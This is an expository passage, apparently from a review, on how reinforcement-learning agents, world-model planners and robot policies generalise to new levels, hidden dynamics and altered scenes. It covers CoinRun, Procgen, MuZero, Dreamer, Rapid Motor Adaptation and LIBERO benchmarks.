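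The yellow gem is a less convincing failure than the others because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. The moved coin is a clearer failure because the coin is visible and only collecting it ever earned a reward.

A reactive policy could handle every moved-coin level by heading for the coin, so this is a case of novelty. Memory might allow a partial recovery, because an agent that reached the wall without the level ending could turn back and search. But in training the level always ends at the wall, so the agent never has a reason to learn to turn back.

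One proposed remedy is to continue training on the test levels. ACE, an agent for *CoinRun*, keeps learning without rewards on levels where the coin has been moved, and its developers report that it learns to go for the coin. This is not zero-shot generalisation, because the agent's weights change after it encounters the new levels.

### What a seed leaves unexplained

Kirk and colleagues object to benchmarks in which the seed is the only thing a researcher can control. Levels from two seeds may differ in background, platform heights and enemy positions at once, so when an agent fails on a new level, researchers cannot tell from the score which change caused the failure. They also cannot test extrapolation along one factor, for example by training on small mazes and testing on large ones. They can test only interpolation across everything the generator varies. Kirk and colleagues recommend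 generators that also let researchers set individual factors.

Agents will face broad variation in use. A delivery robot in an unfamiliar building meets new lighting, new furniture and a new floor plan together, and its owner mainly wants to know whether it still works. For a similar reason, Cobbe and colleagues let their level generators vary the games as much as they could, so an agent has to handle every kind of variation at once to master a Procgen game.

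The reply is a good one for comparing algorithms, but Kirk and colleagues are right about explaining failures, as the moved coin shows. An agent that ignored the coin passed the standard CoinRun test because new seeds never moved the coin. Langosco and colleagues discovered the problem only by changing one factor, the coin's position, by hand. Broad variation protects an agent only if it includes the factor that later changes, and a generator's designers may not think to include it. Justesen and colleagues likewise found that success on human-designed levels depended heavily on how the training generator worked.

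These generators mostly do not vary hidden dynamics. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a Procgen seed can change the layout, appearance and starting positions. *Imagined Autocurricula* describes the new levels as having the same underlying mechanics as the old ones. Some papers do list dynamics among the things that vary, but Zisselman and colleagues, for example, use the word for the positions of walls and keys, which the agent can see.

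BossFight is one small exception, because the seed also sets the enemy's health and sequence of attacks, which a single frame does not reveal. But the seed never changes what the buttons do. Pressing right in CoinRun moves the character right on every level, so a reactive agent with a perfect Procgen score might still fail if the controls were reversed.

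## Comparisons with agents that learn a model and plan

The failures described so far may occur because reactive policies do not look ahead. If that were the only cause, agents that predict the results of their actions and plan accordingly should cope much better with new contexts.

### How a planner uses a world model

A typical world model has two parts, as Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, describe. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state. A predictor takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. The agent can then plan as follows:

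1. It encodes the current image and an image of the goal.
2. It draws many random sequences of actions.
3. For each sequence, it applies the predictor one action at a time to find the latent state where the sequence should end.
4. It scores each sequence by how close that end state is to the goal's latent state.
5. It draws new sequences that resemble the best ones, and repeats steps 3 and 4 several times.
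6. It executes the first few actions of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

This method is known as model predictive control, and the planner in MechanismGrid was one example.

If a planner has a fixed model and starts from only the current observation, it is reactive, like the MechanismGrid planner without transitions, so the proofs about reactive policies apply to it. In the swapped corridor, such a planner needs at least 14 steps on average, no matter how far ahead it searches.

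### Predictions under the wrong dynamics

Suppose a model has learned how a point mass moves under normal controls, and someone then reverses them. The goal is on the right, so the planner pushes right, and the mass moves left. When the agent replans from the new position, the model still predicts that pushing right will move the mass right, so the agent pushes right again and the mass moves further from the goal. Replanning can correct for a mass that moves less far than predicted, but not for one that moves in the opposite direction.

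Training the model on both kinds of control does not solve the problem. Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeMémoire* that a predictor trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the outcomes its input allows. If normal and reversed controls are equally common and the input does not reveal which applies, their opposite effects cancel. The model then predicts zero change in velocity for every push, so all plans look equally good. If 75% of the training contexts have normal controls, the model predicts half the true effect, and in the wrong direction whenever the controls are reversed.

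Many planners receive the last few frames, which may show that a push has been reversed but not the friction of a block the agent has not touched yet. Pinon and colleagues therefore gave a planner a longer memory that persists across episodes. It stores every action the agent has executed, with the latent states before and after each one. A second network summarises these records in a short code, which the predictor receives as an extra input. No weights change at test time.

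They tested the planner on Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The hidden changes affected friction, inertia, motor strength and what the commands do, among other things. They compared the planner with GCBC, a policy that learns by imitating recorded behaviour and does not plan.

| Agent, success on Push-T (%) | In range | Out of range | Unseen kinds of change | Combined changes |
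|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC, no planning | 74.0 | 62.3 | 74.3 | 27.7 |
| Planner trained without memory | 56.3 | 50.3 | 66.5 | 32.0 |
| Planner with memory, left empty | 63.6 | 56.4 | 75.5 | 40.0 |
| Records from different dynamics | 58.1 | 60.9 | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Records cleared after each episode | 67.9 | 59.8 | 75.2 | 42.0 |
| All records from the current dynamics | 86.3 | 72.3 | 84.5 | 53.2 |

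The planner trained without memory did worse than GCBC in three of the four groups, so planning alone gave no general advantage. But on Reacher, a simulated arm, GCBC almost never succeeded, while a planner without this memory succeeded about half the time in range.

Training the planner on varied dynamics without memory made it worse. When trained only on the default dynamics, it succeeded 64.9% of the time in range and 54.3% out of range. The drop would be expected if the varied training taught the model to predict an average.

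With memory, success outside the training range rose from 50.3% to 72.3%. About 6 of those 22 points remained when the memory was empty, so they came from the different training, and the other 16 came from the records. Records from the wrong dynamics helped when they shifted the code in roughly the right direction, but halved success on combined changes.

Clearing the records after each episode removed most of their benefit, so the full-memory test is easier than one in which the agent has only one episode to adapt. But the agent needed little experience. In four contexts with altered commands or a stronger pusher, one earlier episode reduced the error in the block's predicted position from 31 pixels to 12, and 150 episodes reduced it to 10.

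### MuZero on new Procgen levels

Procgen's dynamics are mostly not hidden, so planning might be more useful there. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested this with MuZero, which learns to predict rewards, future returns and its own actions, and uses these predictions to search a tree of possible moves before it acts.

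The study compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent, which is similar to DQN and does not plan. The two agents shared most of their code and network design, and both received the last 15 frames, so the comparison isolates the effect of planning from that of memory. They trained on 500 levels of each game in the hard setting, for 30 million frames. The scores are averages over all 16 games, normalised as in the earlier Procgen comparison.

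| Agent | Plans? | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Q-learning with a learned model | No | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| The same, also reconstructing images | No | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| MuZero | Yes | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| MuZero, also reconstructing images | Yes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| MuZero, also predicting its latent states | Yes | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

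The second agent learns to predict five steps ahead but never uses the predictions to choose an action, so its higher score must come from better internal features. Learning the model raised the score on new levels by 0.09, and planning with it added another 0.05. Planning raised the training score by 0.12, which widened the gap between the training score and the score on new levels.

Better features helped at least as much as planning. Training MuZero to predict its own future latent states raised its score on new levels by 0.14. The Q-learning agent that reconstructed images scored 0.54 without planning, about the same as plain MuZero given the variation between runs.

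Planning with a poor model can hurt performance. In FruitBot, MuZero scored 0.31 on new levels, while plain Q-learning scored 0.69. Anand and colleagues attribute such results to prediction errors that accumulate over successive steps. In Chaser, where the player collects orbs while avoiding enemies, they reconstructed images from MuZero's latent states and found that its predictions of the player's position became wrong within five steps. Training MuZero to predict its latent states raised its Chaser score from 0.24 to 0.89.

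MuZero scored 0.58 on training mazes but −0.25 on new ones, even though Maze seems well suited to planning, since the whole layout is visible and the rules are simple. Zero is the score of an agent trained with blanked-out images, and none of the seven agents in the study scored above it on new mazes.

Planners can also overfit to a small set of training levels. When trained on 10 levels, MuZero scored 0.73 on those levels and 0.07 on new ones. With unlimited training levels, it scored 0.71 in training and 0.68 on new levels. Training MuZero to predict latent states hardly helped with 10 levels, so this method also needs varied data.

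### New tasks for the same robot arm

Anand and colleagues also tested MuZero on Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. When only the position of the goal was new, both MuZero and Q-learning succeeded at least 97% of the time. Both did much worse on entirely new tasks, such as pushing an object after learning to pick things up.

After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded 97.6% of the time on those tasks and 26.5% on new ones. Q-learning succeeded 85.2% of the time on the training tasks and 6.8% on new ones. After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded 17.7% of the time on new tasks and Q-learning 10.8%. Reconstructing images made little difference.

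The arm moves the same way in every task, so a good model of its motion should still be useful in a new one. But the agent must also find out what the new task rewards, because it cannot plan towards an unknown goal. The agent received its recent rewards as input. These could in principle reveal the task, but only if its actions had earned informative rewards. Anand and colleagues suggest that planners need better exploration to find such rewards. They also suspect the model was inaccurate in situations the training tasks did not require.

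### Dreamer agents that receive or infer the context

Dreamer trains a policy on imagined episodes that its world model generates, and the policy then acts without searching. The world model has a recurrent state, so the policy can use information from earlier in the episode.

*Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid et al., 2024) tested Dreamer on CARL tasks with unfamiliar physics. One agent trained only at the default settings. Another trained on 100 contexts without seeing their values. A third received the context values as part of each observation, and a fourth, the contextual model, used them throughout its predictions and its policy. The table shows the agents' scores on contexts outside the training range, scaled so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches an expert trained on a similar context.

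| Agent | CartPole, new pole lengths: numbers | CartPole: images | Walker, new motor strengths: numbers | Walker: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default context only | 0.995 | 0.059 | 0.479 | 0.461 |
| Varied contexts, values hidden | 0.996 | 0.169 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| Values added to observation | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.597 | 0.635 |
| Contextual model | 1.000 | 0.374 | 0.674 | 0.623 |

In CartPole, the result depends almost entirely on how the agent observes the pole. Even the agent trained on one pole length scored 0.995 when it received positions and velocities as numbers, but it scored only 0.059 when it received images. The new lengths therefore required little new behaviour, and most of the failure must come from difficulty working out the state from unfamiliar images.

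Prasanna and colleagues found further evidence in the models' reconstructed images. When the pole was longer than any in training, the model that received the pole's length as part of the observation drew the longest pole it had trained on. The contextual model tried to extend the pole beyond that length.

The walking robot lost about half its score even with numerical observations instead of images, so images were not the only cause of the loss. Knowing the motor strength helped, but did not bring the robot up to the expert's level. When gravity and motor strength were both outside the training range, the contextual model scored 0.677 with numerical observations, while the agent with hidden context scored 0.764. Giving a model the true context values can therefore also lower its score when those values are outside the training range.

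Real agents often have no access to these values. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) extend Dreamer with a network that infers the context from a short window of recent observations and actions. The network learns by predicting the next observation. Their agent, DALI, scored up to 96.4% higher than agents without context information. When extrapolating, it often beat agents that received the true context.

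Dreamer's recurrent state could also infer the context, but it has to store everything else about the episode too. Röder and colleagues argue that evidence about gravity, for example, may get lost among details of the current motion. They prove that a short window is enough if recent motion depends little on the distant past and the agent's actions make the contexts distinguishable. The required window length grows with log(1/δ), where δ is the share of context information that may be missing, so reducing δ from 10% to 1% roughly doubles it.

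The theorem guarantees only that DALI's recurrent state contains almost as much information about the context as Dreamer's, so it does not show that DALI improves on Dreamer's memory. The measured scores are better evidence of an advantage.

DALI's inferred context also affects its predictions sensibly. When the researchers changed the number representing gravity in that context, objects in the imagined episodes fell faster or slower.

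### Models tied to a place or a colour

A learned model can also fail when the dynamics have not changed. *Before We Adapt* trains two kinds of agent in one room of a gridworld and tests their models in other rooms. Dyna-Q learns partly from transitions that its model generates, and TD-MPC plans three steps ahead in a latent space. Moving forward works the same way in every room, so what the agents learned about it should carry over.

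The result depends on what the agents observe. Both models predicted much less accurately in new rooms when the agents observed their global position and direction. Accuracy was far more stable when the agents observed distances to the nearest obstacles instead, and was in between when they observed both.

The new rooms also had different layouts, so a separate test moved an identical room 26 or 39 cells sideways. The models that used global position still got worse. The training room is 13 cells wide, so even the smaller move puts every horizontal coordinate outside the training range. The distances to the walls stay the same, so a model that receives only these distances gets the same inputs as in training.

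Local distances suit this test especially well, but they would not be enough for a task that depends on the agent's location. The experiment also measures prediction error, not success at reaching goals. Still, it shows that learning a latent state did not remove the problem. A simple classifier that could predict the agent's direction from TD-MPC's latent states in the training room did not always work in other rooms.

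Changes in colour can have a similar effect. Maes and colleagues tested several planners on Push-T while changing only how the scene looked, which does not affect how the block moves. LeWM, a planner that learns its encoder and predictor together, succeeded in 50.8% of episodes in the unchanged scene, 12.0% when the agent had a different colour, and 6.0% when the background did.

Another planner, DINO-WM, uses an image encoder pretrained on a large and varied set of images. Changing the agent's colour reduced its success rate only from 20.0% to 18.0%, so it was more stable under this change, but it started from a much lower rate. Changing the agent's size reduced its success rate to 4.0%.

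The planners' prediction errors were larger on unfamiliar scenes, but within each kind of scene, successful and failed plans had similar errors, so the size of the errors did not explain which episodes failed. Whether an error ruins a plan can depend more on where it occurs than on how large it is.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested planners on tasks in which every position and action was familiar, but many combinations of them were rare in training. The models were trained on expert demonstrations of four tasks and tested on eight variants with new goals. In Avoid-T, for example, an agent whose model was trained on Push-T, where the task is to push a T-shaped block, has to move around the block without touching it.

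The demonstrations give the model a misleading shortcut. In Push-T, an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model can therefore predict the next position well without using the action it receives:

predicted P(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s),

where T gives the true effect of each action and π is the expert's behaviour. If the expert always takes the same action in a state, this formula makes no extra errors on the training data. But when a planner considers moving away from the block, the model predicts that the agent will approach it anyway.

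The models seem to rely partly on this shortcut. When Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed and changed the action, the models' predictions changed less in regions where the expert's behaviour was strongly biased. A small change is not necessarily an error, so this test alone cannot show how many failures the shortcut caused.

The training data fit "the agent moves as commanded" and "the agent moves towards the block" equally well, just as CoinRun's training data fit two rules before the coin was moved. This time the mistake is in the model, so planning further ahead cannot correct it.

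To find out how many failures came from using images as input, Nam and colleagues also trained models on the true positions of all objects. With these models, planning worked as well as before or better on variants that required only free movement. It got worse on variants that required contact, such as pushing a block or inserting a peg, where prediction errors often grew to between 10 and 1,000 times their earlier size. A push works only if the agent touches the object in the right place, whereas an agent moving through open space can reach a goal by many routes.

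Models that learned from images also failed on some of the free-movement variants. In one case, an agent had to follow a new route through two rooms it already knew. Every image was familiar and prediction error fell, but planning succeeded less often. Nam and colleagues suggest that distances between latent states did not match the distances that mattered for the task, so the planner was optimizing the wrong objective.

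### Networks that plan without a separate model

Some networks learn to plan even though their designers gave them neither a world model nor a search procedure. The main evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained several networks on Sokoban with ordinary reinforcement learning. After a billion steps, a recurrent network called DRC solved 99% of new levels. Two networks without memory solved 96% and 92%, while I2A, an agent designed to simulate future steps, solved 84%. Reactive policies can therefore generalise well to new layouts, even in a puzzle that seems to require planning.

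DRC learned much faster. After 20 million steps it solved 80% of new levels, while none of those other agents had passed 25%. It also solved considerably more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

Such behaviour is only indirect evidence of planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC network and found activity that represented future moves. Changing this activity changed what the agent did. The network seemed to search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that plans found in a similar network predicted actions about 50 steps ahead.

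The network also contains part of a world model. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found weights that encode how each move changes a position on the board. The network uses them to extend a planned path one square at a time. Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently capable agent must encode such information, and these weights encode some of it.

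DRC has a recurrent state that carries information from one step to the next, so it is not a reactive policy. At the start of a level, it sometimes walks in circles, which gives it more time to compute. A deterministic reactive policy would never leave such a circle, because it would choose the same move each time the board returned to the same position. DRC eventually leaves because its recurrent state has changed.

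But DRC needs memory for a different reason than an agent with hidden controls does. A Sokoban board shows everything relevant, so DRC uses its memory to store unfinished calculations rather than facts that have disappeared from view. A large enough reactive network could do the same calculations within a single step. Whether an agent plans is therefore independent of whether it is reactive. For example, a chess program that plans by searching afresh from the current position at every move is still reactive.

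The Sokoban experiments tested DRC on new and larger levels under the same rules. The weights that extend DRC's plans are fixed after training, so if the controls were swapped, the network would probably plan routes that its moves no longer followed. Its recurrent state could in principle detect the mismatch, but Sokoban training doesn't reward it for learning to do so.

### What planning, representation and evidence contribute

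Planning helps most when the rules stay the same and the model predicts them accurately. Even then the benefit can be modest, as on Procgen, and a reactive network with enough training may do nearly as well. The representation determines whether the agent can apply what it knows to a new colour, place or combination. Planning cannot make up for a bad representation, because the search starts from the encoder's output and uses it to measure success.

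When the hidden dynamics change, the agent needs new evidence about them, which neither deeper search nor a better encoder can supply. How much that evidence helps depends on the rest of the agent and on the task. When Pinon and colleagues added their memory to a second planner, its success rate outside the training range rose from the original version's 35.0% to 62.3% on Reacher, but only from 66.2% to 66.9% on Push-T.

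## Evidence from robots and large pretrained policies

A robot that walks off pavement onto sand experiences a hidden change in dynamics, much like the ones researchers program into simulators. Tests on robots and large pretrained models can therefore show whether the laboratory findings matter in practice, although most controlled comparisons still take place in simulation.

### A walking robot that estimates its load and footing

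Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a four-legged robot to walk without a camera. The robot weighs 12 kg and senses its joints, its tilt and which feet are touching the ground. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, trains two networks in simulation:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a walking policy that knows the true conditions, including load, friction and motor strength. An encoder compresses these 17 quantities into eight numbers, which the policy receives as input.
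2. An adaptation module learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions. The policy acts on the module's estimates during this phase, so the training data include what happens after a wrong estimate.

On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second without changing any weights. As with context inference in simulation, it forms the estimate by comparing commands with results. For example, a heavily loaded leg moves less than the policy commanded.

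| Policy in simulation | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Receives the true conditions | 76.2 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5 |
| Domain randomisation | 62.4 |
| Estimates the physical quantities themselves | 56.5 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation with the module off | 52.1 |

Switching off the module lowers performance by 21 percentage points, but this exaggerates the value of inference, because the policy learned to rely on an input that it no longer gets. A policy trained with domain randomisation is a fairer comparison, and the policy with the module outperforms it by 11 points. Even the domain-randomised policy is not strictly reactive, since it also receives its previous action and can compare it with the result.

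The policy trained with domain randomisation fails 38% of the time, and a policy given the true conditions still fails 24% of the time, so missing information accounts for only about 14 of the 38 percentage points. The test was also demanding, because conditions went slightly beyond the training range and changed about once every 100 steps within an episode.

Directly estimating quantities such as friction and mass worked worse than ignoring them. Different combinations of these quantities can affect the robot's motion in the same way, and the policy only needs enough information to adjust the robot's gait. Kumar and colleagues also tried feeding the recent history straight into the policy, which produced unnatural gaits and poor results in simulation. Having the history was not enough, as with the recurrent agent on CartPole with reversible controls.

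The real robot walked with loads of up to 12 kg, although training had only included loads up to 6 kg. With the module off, it rarely fell but stopped moving forward above 8 kg. With the module on, it crossed foam and a mattress in every trial, although its simulator had contained no soft ground, and it crossed an oily sheet in 90% of runs. On the oil, the module's estimate changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed afterwards.

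These indoor tests had about five trials each. On the real robot, Kumar and colleagues compared their method only with the manufacturer's controller and the version with the module off, to avoid damaging the robot. They therefore compared it with domain randomisation only in simulation.

### Robot arms with faults that a camera cannot show

Many newer robots use vision-language-action policies, which map camera images and a written instruction to movements. These policies usually learn by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. Most are close to reactive, because they choose a short sequence of commands, called a chunk, from the current observation. They respond less well than a reactive policy in one way, because the later commands in a chunk are based on an image that is out of date by the time the robot carries them out.

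Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAda*, tested five large pretrained policies on simulated arms with hidden faults and loads. In one case the arm carried out only half of every command. In another, an invisible 35-newton load pulled it down. The researchers left the policies unchanged and added a module that corrects their commands:

1. After each chunk, a network trained on the normal robot works out which commands would have made that robot move as the arm just did. If the arm moved half as far as it should have, the answer is half the original command.
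2. The module weighs three explanations by how well they predicted this result. Either nothing has changed, or the arm scales and shifts every command, or its response depends on its state, as when it picks up something heavy.
3. It adjusts the next chunk accordingly. For an arm at half strength, it roughly doubles the commands.

The average success rate across the five policies and eleven hidden changes rose from 27.8% to 62.9%. The module's estimate of the arm's strength reached the true value within four to six chunks.

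The unmodified policies were trained for a normal robot, so they may have failed because the conditions were new as well as because they lacked information. A better comparison is a version of one policy, π0, that other researchers had retrained for robustness. When the simulator altered commands systematically, π0 succeeded 43.5% of the time, the retrained version 56.1%, and π0 with the module 83.0%. Under pushes, the retrained version succeeded 40.8% of the time, compared with 34.8% for π0 with the module. Recent motion reveals a constant fault but probably provides little information about the next push.

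Inference can also hurt performance. A module in the style of Rapid Motor Adaptation raised one policy's success rate under hidden changes from 33.0% to 44.8%, but when nothing had changed, it lowered success by more than the five points the researchers allowed.

### Objects that are not where they used to be

Researchers often test vision-language-action policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with tiny changes in where objects start. Policies that succeed more than 90% of the time on these tests failed when the researchers moved the objects further. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, and the stronger π0.5 fell to zero at around 0.4.

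The arms kept reaching for the old position. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the policy closed the gripper on empty air. This resembles the moved coin in CoinRun, because "reach for the bottle" and "reach for the usual spot" produced the same movements in training. The failure is a case of novelty, since the camera shows the bottle's new position and a policy without memory could succeed. The problem is also not specific to reinforcement learning, because these policies learned by imitation.

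*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven features of the tasks, none of them physical dynamics. Its results include RIPT-VLA, a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

| Policy, success (%) | Unchanged | Camera position | Robot's starting pose | Lighting | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (imitation) | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| RIPT-VLA (reinforcement) | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 87.9 | 76.5 |
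| π0 (imitation) | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |

RIPT-VLA was trained with reinforcement learning but is about as fragile as OpenVLA-OFT, so reinforcement learning alone does not make a policy robust. More varied demonstrations helped with some changes more than others. After further training on over 20,000 of them, the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera positions, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses.

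Newer methods have reduced some of these failures more than others. The method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to the observed scene instead of in fixed coordinates. It scored 98.3% under new lighting, 69.7% with new camera positions and 66.0% with new starting poses. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports large gains on visual changes, but failures involving language and starting poses remain.

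Some policies barely use their instructions. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm often reached for the original object.

### Visible and hidden changes on the same policies

Hidden physical changes can do more or less damage than visible ones, depending on the changes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven policies with 22 disturbances. The policies kept on average 33% of their normal success rate when part of the camera image was covered, and 70% when the friction and mass of objects were changed by up to a factor of two.

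Results on another benchmark, RoboTwin-Phys, show the opposite. Zhang and colleagues report that π0.5's success rate fell from 76.8% to 31.6% when the physical conditions, table geometry and camera pose were changed together. Changes to appearance and layout alone lowered it by at most six percentage points.

The two results are compatible, because a hidden change matters only if it requires different actions. A gripper can often lift a mug of twice the usual weight with the same movement, but an arm that carries out half of each command needs different commands. Covering the image can hide the object the robot is looking for, so it isn't purely a change of appearance.

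The percentages in *LIBERO-MOR* also need caution, because something besides the strength of the disturbance may be lowering the scores. One policy kept about 68% of its normal success under both mild and strong motion blur, and other mild disturbances also lowered success by about a third.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation on simulated pick-and-place tasks. Reinforcement learning did better when the objects or instructions were new and when the movement had to change, but the two did equally well when the change was visual.

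According to *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning in the study succeeded on average about 94% of the time in familiar conditions and 75% in unseen ones, compared with 78% and 55% for imitation. Its advantage was 16 points in familiar conditions and 20 in unseen ones, so most of it reflects a better policy overall. In the 2026 paper's repeat of the training, the policy trained by imitation was stronger than the original one but still clearly worse than the policy trained by reinforcement.

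In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a world model to reduce the number of real attempts needed to train a policy by reinforcement learning. The trained policy acts without planning. They began with OpenVLA-OFT, trained to imitate 300 demonstrations per task. The world model then generated videos of what the policy's actions would do, another network classified each generated attempt as a success or failure, and reinforcement learning used those labels to update the policy. Because demonstrations contain few failures, the researchers also trained the world model on the policy's own real attempts.

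They tested the new policy on three tasks with a moved object, a new background or a new texture. Its average success rate was 29.6%, compared with 23.7% for the imitated policy. On the unaltered versions of these tasks, the new policy averaged at least 42.2% and the imitated policy 30.2%. The new policy did better in both settings, but its improvement on the altered tasks was less than half that on the unaltered ones, so the generalisation gap grew.

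The new policy did learn to recover from some mistakes. When fitting a square piece over a stick, the imitated policy sometimes hit the stick and kept pushing until time ran out. The new policy lifted the piece, realigned it and tried again. Its imagined training had included collisions, so recovering from one could earn a reward. On a real robot, it succeeded in 70% of 30 trials, compared with 53% for the imitated policy, but this difference of only five trials could be due to chance.

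### A planner on new layouts and tasks

Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) kept the world model at test time in *World Action Planner*. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, proposes a movement. The world model generates a video of the predicted result, and the vision-language model corrects the movement if the video shows an obvious problem, such as a can about to hit the rim of a basket. The system then uses the world model to simulate several similar movements and executes the best one.

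| System, success (%) | Two known tasks in a row | New layout | New task | New task, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (imitation) | 9.6 | 1.7 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Cosmos Policy (imitation) | 2.4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Same planner without imagination | 42.0 | 37.7 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| World Action Planner | 72.0 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 |

In the first test, the policies trained by imitation often completed one task and then almost stopped moving, because no demonstration covered the move from the end of that task to the start of the next. In new layouts, they again reached for old positions.

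The planner without imagination beats π0.5 by 36 points in new layouts, so a large part of the improvement comes from the vision-language model's ability to locate objects. Imagination adds another 44 points. For new tasks, the system's world model trained on 50 exploratory attempts in the test environment, or on ten failed attempts with the real robot, so these results are not zero-shot. In simulation, the policies trained by imitation used the same 50 attempts, but exploratory attempts are poor examples to imitate.

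Zhang, Huang and Du also give a theoretical reason to expect planning to transfer. If all tasks share the same dynamics, every observed transition helps the planner with every task, whereas an expert's action shows only what to do in one task. So in the worst case, an imitator's error grows with the number of tasks, while the planner's does not.

But their guarantee favours planning only when the number of tasks exceeds roughly H⁴|S||A|/ε, where H is the episode length, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the acceptable error. For 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and an error of 1, that is about four million tasks, so the theorem does not account for the experimental results. It also assumes that all tasks share the same dynamics, so it does not cover reversed controls or a weakened arm.

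### When a policy sees its context and ignores it

A policy can also fail when its input includes the context. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, explain one way this happens with a bandit, a problem in which each episode consists of a single choice. The agent sees two numbers, z₁ and z₂, which are the rewards for actions 1 and 2. They are either (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6), so the agent only has to pick the larger. It chooses action 1 with probability

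σ(w₁z₁ − w₂z₂ + b),

where σ turns any number into a probability. The weights w₁ and w₂ make the choice depend on the context, while b is a preference for action 1 in both contexts. All three start at zero, and reinforcement learning adjusts them.

If the contexts are equally common, their effects on b cancel, while the weights grow and the agent learns to choose the larger reward. If the first context makes up 80% of training, b grows quickly because favouring action 1 is usually right. The paper's equations imply that the log-odds of the right action in the common context initially rise 76 times as fast as in balanced training. In the rare context they fall almost as fast, so the agent gets worse there.

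The mistake can last a long time because an agent that rarely tries action 2 gets little evidence that action 2 is sometimes better. Always choosing action 1 also earns almost as much in training as using the context does, an average of 0.56 compared with 0.60. But if the second context makes up 80% of the test, always choosing action 1 earns 0.44, less than the 0.50 from choosing at random.

With enough training, the agent eventually learns to use the context, but in the paper's example where one context made up 80% of training, the fixed preference remained after 800,000 updates. Weight decay, a common technique for keeping weights small, can make the preference permanent. In the paper's calculations, this happened when one context made up 70% or more of training. At 60%, the agent did nearly as well as with balanced training.

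This policy has no memory and doesn't need any, so missing information cannot explain its failure. The robots that ignore their instructions may have a related problem. If the scene in a LIBERO task already shows what to do, a policy gains little during training from using the instruction.

Similarly, a language model's prompt can contain its history, but the model's weights determine whether that history changes its next action. If a model trains on separate tasks, it isn't rewarded for using what it learned in an earlier one. Extra history can even hurt performance. In a grid navigation task, the language model Qwen3.6-27B scored higher on its first attempt than on later ones, when its prompt also contained part of the map and its own notes.

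Chen, Shi and colleagues therefore trained models on sequences of related tasks. In one set of tasks, the agent uses buttons A to D to cross a grid with holes, and each environment randomly assigns the four directions to the buttons. After each task, the model writes a hint for the next task in the same environment. The training objective for every attempt and every hint includes the rewards from later tasks, so the model is rewarded for discovering and recording what the buttons do.

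Before training, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, solved 18% of first tasks and 28% of fourth tasks. After training, it solved 45% and 76%. The first task stays hard because the agent may fall into a hole before it can find out what the buttons do. If the starting cell has holes on three sides, the agent's first move fails 75% of the time.

### What tests in the field leave out

Kumar and colleagues' robot walked outdoors on sand, mud and tall grass without a failure and succeeded in 70% of trials on a staircase. Researchers do not control the context outdoors, and several properties change at once, as with Procgen seeds, so the results do not show which one caused a failure. Kumar and colleagues also tested no other policy outdoors for comparison.

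The best possible result for a real robot is also unknown. In simulation, researchers can estimate it with a policy that receives the true conditions, but nobody can give a real robot the exact friction under each foot. A 70% success rate on stairs could be close to the limit for a robot without a camera or far below it, so researchers cannot calculate an optimality gap. The same problem arises for a language-model agent working for a user, because the best answer is often unknown.

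Failures are also hard to study. In their indoor tests, Kumar and colleagues stopped testing a method after two trials if it failed badly. None of these studies measured how often robots fail in everyday use, so they cannot show how often hidden changes cause those failures.

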